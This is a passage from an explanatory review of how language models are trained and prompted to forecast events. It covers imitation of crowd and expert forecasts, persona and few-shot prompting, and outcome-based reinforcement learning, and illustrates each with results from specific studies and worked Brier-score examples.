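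*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on complete forecasting runs, including searches, by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 230 new events, the smaller model's Brier score fell from 0.924 to 0.749 and its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8%. These scores appear to sum the squared errors over all possible answers, so always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. The trained model did worse than that on those questions, scoring 0.539, though it improved from 0.704. It also made 3.7 tool calls per forecast, up from 1.4, so some of the gain may come from gathering more information. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from better judgment.

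### The crowd forecast as the target

The best-known early attempt to learn from crowd forecasts used Autocast, a dataset of 6,707 questions from three forecasting tournaments. Zou, Xiao and colleagues released Autocast with a collection of news sorted by date in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022). They trained models on questions that closed or resolved before May 2021 and tested them on later ones.

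The FiD Static model read ten articles per question and was trained on the outcomes. The FiD Temporal model read one article per day and made a new forecast each day. Its target was the average of that day's crowd forecast and the outcome, so if the crowd said 40% and the event happened, the target was 70%. The crowd forecast was included because it should change when important news arrives, which the outcome alone can't show.

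Training with crowd forecasts made almost no difference to accuracy but improved calibration. FiD Temporal, which used the crowd forecasts, scored 37.8 on a combined measure averaged over model sizes, compared with 37.2 for FiD Static, though the best single model was a static one. The best accuracy on true-or-false questions was 65%, against 92% for the crowd's last forecast before each question closed. Zou and colleagues report a calibration error of 40% for the largest static model, 17% for the models trained with crowd forecasts and 8% for the crowd.

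We would expect this if the model mainly learned how confident to be from the crowd's forecasts. Unlike a target of 100%, a target of 70% discourages extreme forecasts. But the two models also differed in design and in the news they used, so the crowd forecasts may not fully explain the result.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used the crowd forecast alone as the training target. Levy used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models that read a short news summary and forecast the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. The reward measured agreement with the current market price, using the log score the forecast would earn on average if that price were the true probability. Levy chose prices because a single outcome is a noisy signal.

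After training, the models' average scores were between −0.31 and −0.42, compared with −0.62 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that small models can learn to approximate market prices from a few paragraphs of news. The comparison doesn't establish that they forecast events better than Claude, because Levy scored both against prices and only the small models were trained to match them. Longer summaries improved Claude's scores much more than the trained models' scores. The trained models also followed bad summaries. One summary wrongly implied that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had collapsed before the deadline, and a model answered 100% when the market was near zero. In a note added in October 2026, Levy reports that eight of the 1,024 summaries contained the market price or something close to it, too few to explain the gap with Claude.

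### The model's own best forecasts

Halawi and colleagues chose to train on the model's own reasoning because good human reasoning was scarce. They had a GPT-4 system write 73,632 forecasts with rationales on 3,762 past questions from five platforms, varying the prompts and the news articles.

Training the model on only its best-scoring attempt at each question would reward luck. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's attempts range from 50% to 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores best, and if it doesn't, the 50% forecast does. The forecasts it trains on would average 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%, so the model would learn to overstate the chance.

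Halawi and colleagues reduced this risk in two ways. They kept a forecast only if it had a better Brier score than the crowd's and was within 15 percentage points of the crowd's. They then replaced its probability with the average of the model's and the crowd's. If the crowd said 70% and the event happened, the forecasts they kept were between 70% and 85%, and the probabilities used for training were between 70% and 77.5%. If it didn't happen, the training probabilities were between 62.5% and 70%. The model was therefore trained on its own reasoning, but with the crowd's probabilities shifted by at most 7.5 points toward the outcome.

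Of the 73,632 forecasts, 13,253 passed the filter, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on the most recent 6,000 of those. The full system searched for news, took three forecasts from the fine-tuned model and three from a newer GPT-4 without fine-tuning, and combined them with a trimmed mean. The 914 test questions all opened after June 1, 2023, by which time the models' training data had ended.

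| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.149 |
| Full system | 0.179 |
| System without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| System without fine-tuning or news | 0.206 |
| Always the base rate (37%) | 0.234 |

News improved the score by 0.020 and fine-tuning by a further 0.007. The system was well calibrated, unlike the models the researchers had tested without news, but they attribute this to combining forecasts as well as to fine-tuning. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as the fine-tuned GPT-4 (0.183 against 0.182), so the method doesn't seem to need a very strong model.

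Filtering can also change the mix of outcomes. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes an open model that learned to predict whether a set of training data would make another model misbehave. The researchers sampled up to 20 forecasts per case and kept the best one if its Brier score was below 0.25, meaning it gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. About 26% of the original cases were positive, but only 12% of those kept were, probably because the model seldom gave positive cases more than 50%. A model trained on this selection will give forecasts that are too low, even if its reasoning is good. Rebalancing the examples might fix this, but the researchers left that for future work.

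### Learning from outcomes and human forecasts together

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, which corrects another model's forecasts. The calibrator, a small Llama model with a billion weights, takes the question and the first model's probability as input. It outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, built from beta distributions. A beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α ÷ (α + β). The output's mean is the corrected forecast, and its width shows the uncertainty in that forecast.

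The training loss has two parts. The first is the negative log score of the predicted mean against the outcome. The second measures how far the predicted beta distribution is from the spread of human forecasts on the same question. The first part can't determine the distribution's width because it depends only on the mean. For example, the mean is 0.6 both with α = 3 and β = 2 and with α = 30 and β = 20, but the second distribution is much narrower. If most forecasters said about 60%, the narrower distribution fits their forecasts better.

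This design also handles the ministry example without repeated sampling. If the human forecasts cluster at 95% on some questions and at 5% on others that look identical, the calibrator can learn a curve with two peaks. It then reports the mean, 50%.

Dai and colleagues trained it on 7,824 questions from Polymarket and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. For Polymarket they had no individual forecasts, so they used the spread of prices over time. The results with Claude Sonnet 4 as the first model were:

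| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.72 |
| Simple rescaling (Platt scaling) | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.72 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.73 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.74 |
| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.96 |

In the test set, 17% of questions resolved to Yes, so always forecasting 17% would give a Brier score of about 0.141, slightly better than Claude alone. Most of the improvement came from correcting Claude's overconfidence, and Platt scaling, which fits just two parameters, corrected it almost as well. Adding human forecasts to the outcomes lowered the Brier score by 0.001 to 0.003 and raised AUC for all seven models Dai and colleagues tried, but calibration error fell for four models and rose for three.

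In a smaller comparison, the calibrator did about as well when it trained on human forecasts alone as when it also trained on outcomes. Imitating a good crowd can evidently replace outcomes as a source of calibration. The corrected forecasts were better calibrated than the crowd's but far less informative. The comparison with the crowd is somewhat unfair because the calibrator gets no news, while the crowd's average includes market prices from late in the forecasting period, when the answer may be nearly clear.

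### Can an imitator beat its experts?

The usual objection to imitation training is that a model can't become better than the forecasters it imitates. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model trained only on market forecasts will have trouble beating the market, and recommends training on outcomes as well.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the claim. A perfect imitator of ten experts gives each expert's answer a tenth of the time, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's. The proof assumes that the imitator sees everything the experts see. If it doesn't, it can do much worse than any of them, as in the ministry example.

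But the proof covers only a model that samples from everything it has learned. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chess games and had them choose their most likely move almost every time, which amounts to a majority vote among the imitated players. Models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players, which the researchers link to a lack of diversity in its training games.

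A majority vote suits chess moves, but probabilities call for an average. For any group of forecasts on one question,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

If two experts say 60% and 90% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, or 0.085 on average, while their average forecast of 75% has a squared error of 0.0625. The average forecast's squared error is never larger than the experts' average. Here the average forecast is still worse than the better expert's, but over many questions it can beat the best expert if different people make different mistakes. Halawi and colleagues cite an analysis by Metaculus in which the combined forecast of all users consistently beat that of the 5, 10 or 30 users with the best records. A model that reproduced the crowd forecast would therefore probably beat most individual experts, but it would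 do no better than the crowd.

A model that imitates many experts can average out their individual errors, but not the errors they all share. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on statements by 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts. The model answered more than 80% correctly because the experts' errors were independent and canceled out. Human forecasters read the same newspapers, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A model can also outperform its experts without independent errors if people write mostly about what they know. It can then learn about inflation from economists and about elections from pollsters, and do better overall than either group. This worked in the paper's simulations, and it seems plausible for forecasting platforms, where people choose their own questions.

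Dai and colleagues tested the effect of a biased crowd by moving every human forecast in the training data halfway toward 50%. The calibrator learned the same underconfidence, even though it was also training on outcomes, and its error rose from 0.036 to 0.174. It could still tell likely events from unlikely ones about as well as before, with its AUC falling only from 0.744 to 0.733.

Filtering examples by outcome is a more promising way to beat the crowd, since outcomes contain information that the crowd didn't have. The evidence is modest so far. The system built by Halawi and colleagues lost to the crowd on the full test set. It beat the crowd by 0.240 to 0.247 (lower scores are better) on the 22% of forecasts where the crowd was between 30% and 70%, the question was in its early stages and the search had found at least five relevant articles. Mixing one part of the system's forecast with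 four parts of the crowd's improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146, so the system added some information. But the same mixture without fine-tuning scored 0.148, so the imitation training accounts for only part of a small gain.

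## What changes when the prompt contains expert answers?

Developers can also show a model expert forecasts without training it on them. In few-shot prompting, they put a few questions with expert answers in the prompt before the new question. The examples affect only the reply to that prompt. Persona prompting, which takes even less work, leaves out the examples and describes the model as an expert, often as a superforecaster (someone who consistently did better than others in forecasting tournaments).

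### Guessing who wrote the answers

A base model continues a document, and the likely continuation depends on who seems to be writing it:

chance of a reply = Σ (chance of this author, given the prompt) × (chance that this author writes the reply)

The sum is over all possible authors. Researchers usually use the term "latent concepts" instead of "authors" because the same reasoning applies to a document's topic or tone. *Stories in Space* (2026) uses this term.

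Suppose that 5% of the lists of forecasts in a model's training text come from experts. Each answer in the prompt quotes a base rate and gives a precise number, which an expert would do with probability 0.8 and anyone else with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, each such answer multiplies the odds of an expert author by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. The odds start at 5 to 95. After three answers they are 320 to 95, which is a probability of 77%. If experts would give the new event a 10% chance and other writers 40%, the model's average forecast falls as the examples accumulate:

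| Expert answers in the prompt | Chance that the author is an expert | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 38.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 46% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 77% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 98% | 10.5% |

These are averages over many replies. A single reply would say 10% or 40%, as in the ministry example.

Later examples count for less in real models than this calculation implies. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave a Llama model with 8 billion weights up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the voice of a particular personality, such as a narcissist, then measured how likely it was to answer the next question in character. The log odds of an in-character answer grew with the number of examples raised to a power below 1. If that power were one half, the model in the example above would need nine expert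 answers to reach 77%. The Llama model's behavior changed slowly at first, then quickly, then leveled off. The fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data left out of the fitting.

Expert answers in the prompt help only if accurate authors write in a recognizable way. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that models learn to recognize groups of truthful writers by features those writers share. In their test on popular misconceptions, 20 true answers in the prompt made a model substantially more truthful about unrelated questions, but 10 did not. They also trained small models on arithmetic written by invented authors, some reliable and some not. The models could extend an author's reliability to new operations only if the reliable authors had something in common. Good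 forecasters probably share some habits, such as citing base rates, but bad forecasters can easily copy them.

### What the examples leave out

Even if the model identifies the author perfectly, it still predicts what the author would write. Suppose a news article in the prompt mentions a customs notice that makes a trade deal unlikely, but the experts in the examples tend to ignore such notices and would say 70%. The model might work out from the notice that the chance is closer to 30%, but 70% is still the most likely continuation of the document. If 30% is right, copying the experts adds (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16 to the expected Brier score.

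The model may also copy little more than the experts' tone or their usual numbers. If all the example forecasts are between 40% and 65%, a forecast of 3% doesn't fit the pattern, even for an event that almost never happens.

Choosing the examples after the outcomes are known favors bold forecasts that happened to come true, just as it does in imitation training. For example, a developer who keeps only forecasts with a Brier score below 0.1 will keep a 90% forecast that came true but never a 60% forecast. Rationales written after the event would probably make this worse, because whoever writes them knows which evidence turned out to matter. A random sample of the expert's record, including the misses, avoids the problem.

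### Base models and assistants

The idea that the model guesses who is writing fits base models best. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer as an assistant, whatever came earlier in the document, so it starts with a much lower probability that an outside expert is writing. If that probability were 0.1% instead of the example's 5%, it would take five expert answers to reach even odds. The model may instead treat the examples as instructions about format. The difference between base and instruction-tuned models is one of degree, though, since Bigelow and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues both got their results with instruction-tuned models.

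Such a model can also follow an instruction to act as an expert, but tests of this outside forecasting have had mixed results. *Principled Personas* (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert personas usually improved performance or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in the persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that every version of an expert persona reduced accuracy on the MMLU exam questions, though the shortest reduced it least. Long personas did improve some other tasks, such as extracting information from a text. The paper suggests that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. Forecasting needs both, so these results don't settle whether a persona will make forecasts better or worse.

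### Thirty-eight ways to ask for a forecast

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct test. It put 100 yes-or-no questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions covered conflicts, elections, economic data, weather and technology, and they resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability. The other 37 prompts each changed one thing about it, and none supplied any news.

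Most of the prompts hardly changed the Brier score. The table shows the change in score from the control prompt (negative is better) and the average distance of the forecasts from 50%.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | n/a | 13.4 |
| "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | 15.9 |
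| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| Superforecaster persona | −0.001 | 17.1 |
| Few-shot examples | +0.007 | 15.4 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. The Bayesian prompt asked the model to start with a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated Bayesian updating without doing the calculation. The other prompt, propose-evaluate-select, had the model propose five answers, evaluate each and select the most promising. Both prompts moved forecasts further from 50%, which hurts accuracy when a model has little relevant knowledge. This can't fully explain the harm, because step-by-step reasoning and the persona moved forecasts about as far as propose-evaluate-select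 did, without the harm.

The few-shot result is weaker evidence about expert answers than it seems, because Schoenegger and colleagues name no expert as the source of the examples. The prompt contained three sample forecasts, of 65%, 40% and 55%, each with a few sentences of reasoning. They were on questions about 2026 that were still open, such as whether India would be the main source of world economic growth. The models could learn the format of a forecast from these examples, but not how a forecaster with a good record thinks. The models also don't seem to have copied the numbers much. All three examples were close to 50%, but the models' forecasts were slightly further from 50% than with the control prompt.

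The study was also too small to detect modest improvements. Each estimated change has a standard error of about 0.005, so the true effect of the few-shot examples could plausibly be between −0.003 and +0.017. A gain of 0.007, which Halawi and colleagues got from fine-tuning, would probably not have been significant. A simpler analysis did find significant gains from three prompts: the one about 100 similar cases, the one about base rates, and one that asked for a general principle before the forecast. But this analysis treated the four models' forecasts on a question as independent, although a surprising outcome worsens all four scores. The main analysis accounted for this, so it deserves more weight.

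Telling the models how their forecasts would be scored didn't help. A prompt that explained the Brier score raised that score by 0.006. Another prompt promised a $100 tip for a perfect forecast of 0% or 100%, falling to nothing at 50%. Such a payment rewards exaggeration, but it moved the average forecast only 2.6 points further from 50% and also raised the Brier score by 0.006. Neither increase was significant.

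In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, to the models tested. Some prompts combined the more promising ideas from the first experiment, some came from tools that write prompts automatically, and others came from earlier research. The best prompt combined base rates, arguments for and against, imagined scenarios and the question about 100 similar cases. It improved the Brier score by 0.009, which was not statistically significant. A long superforecaster persona improved the score by 0.002, and the prompt from Halawi and colleagues made it worse by 0.003.

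The only significant change in the second experiment came from a prompt written by superforecasters, which worsened the score by 0.023. The model had to state its odds, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then give final odds. Forecasts averaged 50% with this prompt, while the models' averages across all prompts were between about 41% and 45%. Forecasts may have been higher with this prompt because the model came up with developments that would make the event more likely and then gave them too much weight. The prompts affected the reasoning models in much the same way as the others.

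These models are all old now, and no published study seems to have repeated the full comparison on 2026 models, but one newer result on Bayesian reasoning is consistent with the earlier findings. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that searches for news and revises its forecast after each step. Murphy compared the agent's own revisions with updates calculated explicitly using Bayes' rule. For the explicit updates, Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and a formula turned the two ratings into an update. On 80 questions, the best explicit version had a Brier score of about 0.117, against 0.088 for the agent's own revisions, even though Murphy tuned the formula on the same questions. Its calibration error was also higher (0.103 against 0.083).

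Murphy also tested a prompt that had the agent keep a running list of evidence for and against the event, along with its current probability estimate. This clearly helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash but did not help GPT-5.4.

Developers still use the superforecaster wording. The prompts in *AlphaBet* and *Forecast-Dojo*, both from the fall of 2026, include the instruction to "reason like a superforecaster" and a note that the model will be scored with a proper scoring rule. The wording takes almost no effort to add, but the evidence from older models gives little reason to expect it to help much.

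### Strategies that work for people

An earlier experiment found that a superforecaster prompt made forecasts clearly worse, though the role may have had little to do with it. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested Google's PaLM 2 on events from a prediction market among Google employees. They set the forecast date at August 1, 2022, just after the model's training data ended, and compared its forecasts on 78 open events with the market's that day. The basic prompt ended with the words "Here is a prediction", which suits a model that continues text. Other prompts added strategies that had helped human forecasters.

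| Forecaster | Brier score | Score with Yes and No weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.122 | 0.196 |
| News headlines | 0.124 | 0.195 |
| Human market | 0.133 | 0.175 |
| Superforecaster persona | 0.148 | 0.210 |
| Arguments on both sides | 0.155 | 0.216 |
| Base rates | 0.156 | 0.254 |
| Average of several expert personas | 0.171 | 0.186 |
| Breaking the event into steps | 0.190 | 0.205 |

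The basic prompt beat the market and every more elaborate prompt. Pratt and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward low probabilities, which helps when most events don't happen. When they reworded each event as its opposite, the average probabilities for the two versions added up to only 86% instead of 100%. Asking for a rationale before the answer consistently raised the forecasts. The superforecaster prompt also asked for a rationale, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of explaining. Almost all of the added error came from events that didn't happen, as one would expect if the prompt simply pushed probabilities up.

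The last column of the table is the average of the score on events that happened and the score on events that didn't. The human market did best by this measure, and Pratt and colleagues conclude that the basic prompt had little real forecasting skill. The bias toward low probabilities is real, but weighting the two scores equally is a poor way to correct for it because the weighted score is no longer proper. Judging from the scores, about a quarter of the events happened. Always answering 25% would then get a weighted score of 0.31, while always answering 50% would get a better score of 0.25, so forecasters can improve their weighted score by overstating the chance of rare events. This may explain why the expert personas rank so much higher in the last column than in the first.

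### When the experts have answered the same question

Expert answers to other questions mostly show the model how experts write. An expert answer to the question the model is forecasting also contains the expert's information, and the evidence that this helps is much stronger.

Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, recreated a quarterly survey in which economists forecast the US economy. They had GPT-4o mini answer as each real participant, based on public details such as the person's education, job and employer. The prompt also contained the economic data available at the time and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. Across 23 variables from 1999 to 2023, the simulated forecasts were often more accurate than the real ones, particularly at longer horizons. The model forecast values for variables such as inflation and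 output rather than probabilities, so the study measures the size of the errors, not calibration.

Hansen and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt. Errors rose slightly without the personal details and significantly without the current data, and accuracy fell drastically without the previous quarter's forecasts. They attribute this last result to judgment and private insight in the old forecasts that the published data lack, which they think the model can extract while avoiding some of the forecasters' biases. Much of the model's accuracy therefore comes from the human panel's forecasts.

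Most of the period studied falls before the model's knowledge cutoff of October 2023, so its forecasts might reflect memorized outcomes. When Hansen and colleagues asked it to recall past figures directly, its errors were on average 16 times as large as those of its forecasts for the current quarter. They also checked the method on data from 2024, after the cutoff. The model is therefore unlikely to be simply reciting figures, but its forecasts may still draw on training data about events such as the recession that began in 2008.

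In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) tested personas on a larger scale, using the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. They had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the survey as each of 2,368 invented economists, and 100 times per round with no persona. Every prompt contained the bank's latest press release and recent economic data. The errors with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31). This partly contradicts the small benefit Hansen and colleagues found, but Hansen's personas described real participants by name, so the model may have known something about those people's views.

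The invented economists also agreed with one another almost completely. For current-year inflation, the standard deviation of their forecasts was typically 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for the human panel. Averaging reduces squared error by the variance of the forecasts, which here is 0.0009 for the personas and about 0.027 for the people. Averaging forecasts from personas played by one model therefore improves accuracy by almost nothing.

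An answer from a different model can be more useful than one from a copy of the same model, which adds little that the model couldn't have produced itself. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three frontier models from different developers became significantly more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts, but copies of the same model did not.

For many questions, a prediction market already provides an expert answer. Murphy found that putting the current market price in the agent's prompt substantially improved its forecasts. The agent's Brier score on 200 market questions was about 0.026, compared with 0.034 for the price alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the agent's accuracy on those questions could have come from the price.

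Adding information can also make forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumors and the latest developments. An advantage of an expert's forecast is that the expert has already weighed the news, but if the forecast is wrong or out of date, nothing in the prompt corrects it.

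## How is a model trained on whether its forecasts came true?

Outcome training rewards a model's own forecasts according to what happened, and it needs no expert answers, either to copy or to put in the prompt. Halawi and colleagues also used outcomes, but only to filter a model's forecasts by Brier score and choose examples for the model to copy. In outcome training, the model also learns from its bad forecasts, and it keeps making new forecasts as it trains.

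### The training loop

Waiting for elections and court rulings would make training slow, so most researchers use events that have already happened but that the model can't know about. For each question, the loop has eight steps:

1. Choose an event from after the model's knowledge cutoff. If the training text contained the result, the reward would go to recall instead of forecasting.
2. Fix a forecast date before the outcome was known. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, picked a random date between the question's opening and its scheduled close.
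3. Give the model the question and only news from before that date.
4. Sample several rollouts. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so both the reasoning and the final probability vary. Turtel and colleagues sampled four per question, while Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public guide from an AI company, uses 32.
5. Read the probability at the end of each rollout. A rollout without a valid number gets a low reward, often the lowest possible.
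6. Score each probability against the outcome, for example with the Brier score, sign reversed.
7. Subtract the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The difference is the rollout's advantage.
8. Update the weights so that every token in a rollout with a positive advantage becomes more likely and every token in a rollout with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Larger advantages have larger effects.

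This method is called group-relative optimization, or GRPO. The original version also divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards, but most forecasting experiments omit that step because it can distort the probabilities.

### One question and four forecasts

Suppose the question is whether a parliament will pass a budget by March 31, and the forecast date is March 1. Four rollouts give 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The budget passes on March 20. The rewards are −0.49, −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01, with an average of −0.21, so the 90% rollout has an advantage of −0.01 + 0.21 = 0.20.

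The 90% rollout gets the biggest boost, although one budget passing doesn't show that 90% was the right forecast. If the budget had failed, the 30% rollout would have gotten it instead. The last column of the table gives each rollout's average advantage over many questions like this one if 70% of the budgets pass, which is 0.7 times its advantage when the budget passes plus 0.3 times its advantage when the budget fails.

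| Forecast | Advantage if the budget passes | Advantage if it fails | Average over many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.28 | +0.32 | −0.10 |
| 50% | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 70% | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| 90% | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.02 |

When events happen 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% earns the most reward over many questions. A single outcome always favors the most extreme forecast on the correct side. Calibrated forecasts are favored only on average, so outcome training takes hundreds or thousands of questions.

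Subtracting the group average removes some of the effect of luck on the rewards. All four rollouts are scored against the same outcome, so a surprise lowers all their rewards. Brier rewards are never above zero, so without the subtraction, if the budget failed, the update would make all four forecasts less likely, even the 30% forecast that came closest. *AlphaBet* proves that the subtraction doesn't change the average direction of the updates. However, if all the rollouts give the same number, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

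Training on the same questions repeatedly is risky. Turtel and colleagues went through theirs once, in chronological order, because further passes caused severe overfitting. On those passes, the model began to learn the answers it had already been rewarded for. The Thinking Machines guide uses two passes over 1,024 questions, but most of the improvement comes in the first.

Researchers can also train models on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected about 500 questions every evening that were expected to resolve the next day. Small models with 3 to 8 billion weights searched the web and made four forecasts per question, and the system stored the rollouts. The following evening, it looked up the outcomes, filled in the rewards and updated the models. On average, it discarded about 36% of the questions because their outcomes weren't available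 in time.

After eight days, Han and colleagues tested each day's version of the models on the same 500 questions, and Brier scores and calibration had generally improved. Live training prevents the model from seeing the outcome in advance, but it limits training to events that resolve quickly, such as the next day's high temperature in Dallas. The models could also visit prediction markets, so they may have learned partly to look up the odds.

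### What the reward can't check

Outcome training avoids the main weakness of imitation. In the ministry example, a Brier reward would favor 50% over the imitator's random 95% or 5%, as long as some rollouts came close to 50%. Outcome training also doesn't require people to write rationales or forecasts, and a crowd's shared mistakes don't limit what the model can learn.

The reward depends only on the final number. If one rollout reaches 70% by finding a good base rate and another reaches it by misreading an article, they get the same reward. Every token in a rollout also gets the same advantage, so a lucky forecast reinforces the bad reasoning that led to it.

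*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) includes a rollout that shows how mixed an outcome-trained model's reasoning can be. The model had to forecast, as of June 11, 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30. It began as if the 2024 election were still ahead, searched for Trump's campaign positions, and lowered its estimate from 15% to 8%. Then it found an April 2026 article about ongoing negotiations and raised its estimate to 75%. Finally, it noted that the rules required Trump to attend in person, while the talks seemed to run through mediators, and it submitted 20%.

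No meeting took place, so the forecast had a good Brier score of 0.04. The forecast was part of a test, but in training, the searches about the 2024 campaign would have been assigned the same advantage as the careful reading of the rules.

The model's text can also become incoherent while its forecasts remain usable. In one version of Turtel and colleagues' training, the model switched between English and Chinese while answering a question about a football player, and some sentences broke off or made no sense. They added penalties for gibberish, out-of-place foreign text and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The penalties also depend only on whether the text reads like an explanation, not on whether the explanation is sound or led to the forecast.

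Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that coherent reasoning isn't necessarily faithful, since a model can reach a conclusion that its written steps don't support. They add that this is especially hard to detect in forecasting because the outcome isn't known yet. Anyone who wants to use the rationale as well as the forecast therefore has to check the rationale separately.

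### Ranking pairs of forecasts

An early experiment used outcomes without calculating a reward for each forecast. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025), two models with 14 billion weights, Phi-4 and a small DeepSeek-R1, each wrote two forecasts with reasoning for every one of 9,800 Polymarket questions, using prompts that included news summaries. If the two forecasts were the same, the model tried again up to four times. The researchers dropped questions whose forecasts still matched, which left 9,427 pairs.

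In each pair of replies, the one with the forecast closer to the outcome ranked higher. If the event didn't happen, for example, 4% ranked above 8%. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-ranked reply in each pair more likely relative to the other.

Fine-tuning can change a model's forecasts for reasons unrelated to the outcomes. The model may pick up facts from the news summaries or get used to the format. The researchers therefore trained a control version of each model on the same pairs with random rankings. They tested all versions on 2,300 later questions, the first of which resolved ten days after the last training question.

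| Model | Untrained | Random rankings | Rankings by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.197 |

These are Brier scores. Both models' gains over their controls were statistically significant, though about a third of Phi-4's improvement also appeared with random rankings. Turtel and colleagues suggest that Phi-4 learned more from the news because its knowledge cutoff was earlier. The much larger GPT-4o scored 0.196, which was not significantly different from either trained model's score.

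But ranking forecasts rewards luck, as does training on only the best-scoring attempt. If an event has a 70% chance, a 90% forecast ranks above a 70% one seven times in ten, so training pushes the model toward 90%. The ranking ignores how much closer one forecast was than the other, so the 90% forecast's large loss when the event doesn't happen counts no more than its small gain when it does.

The results fit this pattern. The share of DeepSeek's forecasts with a Brier score below 0.05, meaning within about 22 percentage points of the outcome, rose from 23% to 33%. The share with a score above 0.5, meaning more than about 70 points off, rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Phi-4 changed in the same way. The average score improved, so the bolder forecasts helped overall, perhaps because the untrained models had been too cautious. The study reports no calibration error, so it doesn't show whether forecasts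 of 90% had become more reliable.

### Rewarding the score itself

In their next study, first released in May 2025, Turtel and colleagues used the full loop with the Brier score as the reward. They trained the same DeepSeek model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, then ran a second experiment with 100,000 more questions that another model had generated from news. The results changed between versions of the paper, and the figures here are from the latest, dated December 2025.

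The researchers compared several training methods. The two best were GRPO without dividing by the spread of rewards, and ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of the group average. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question resolved.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, untrained | 0.215 | 0.089 |
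| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division, 110,000 questions | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

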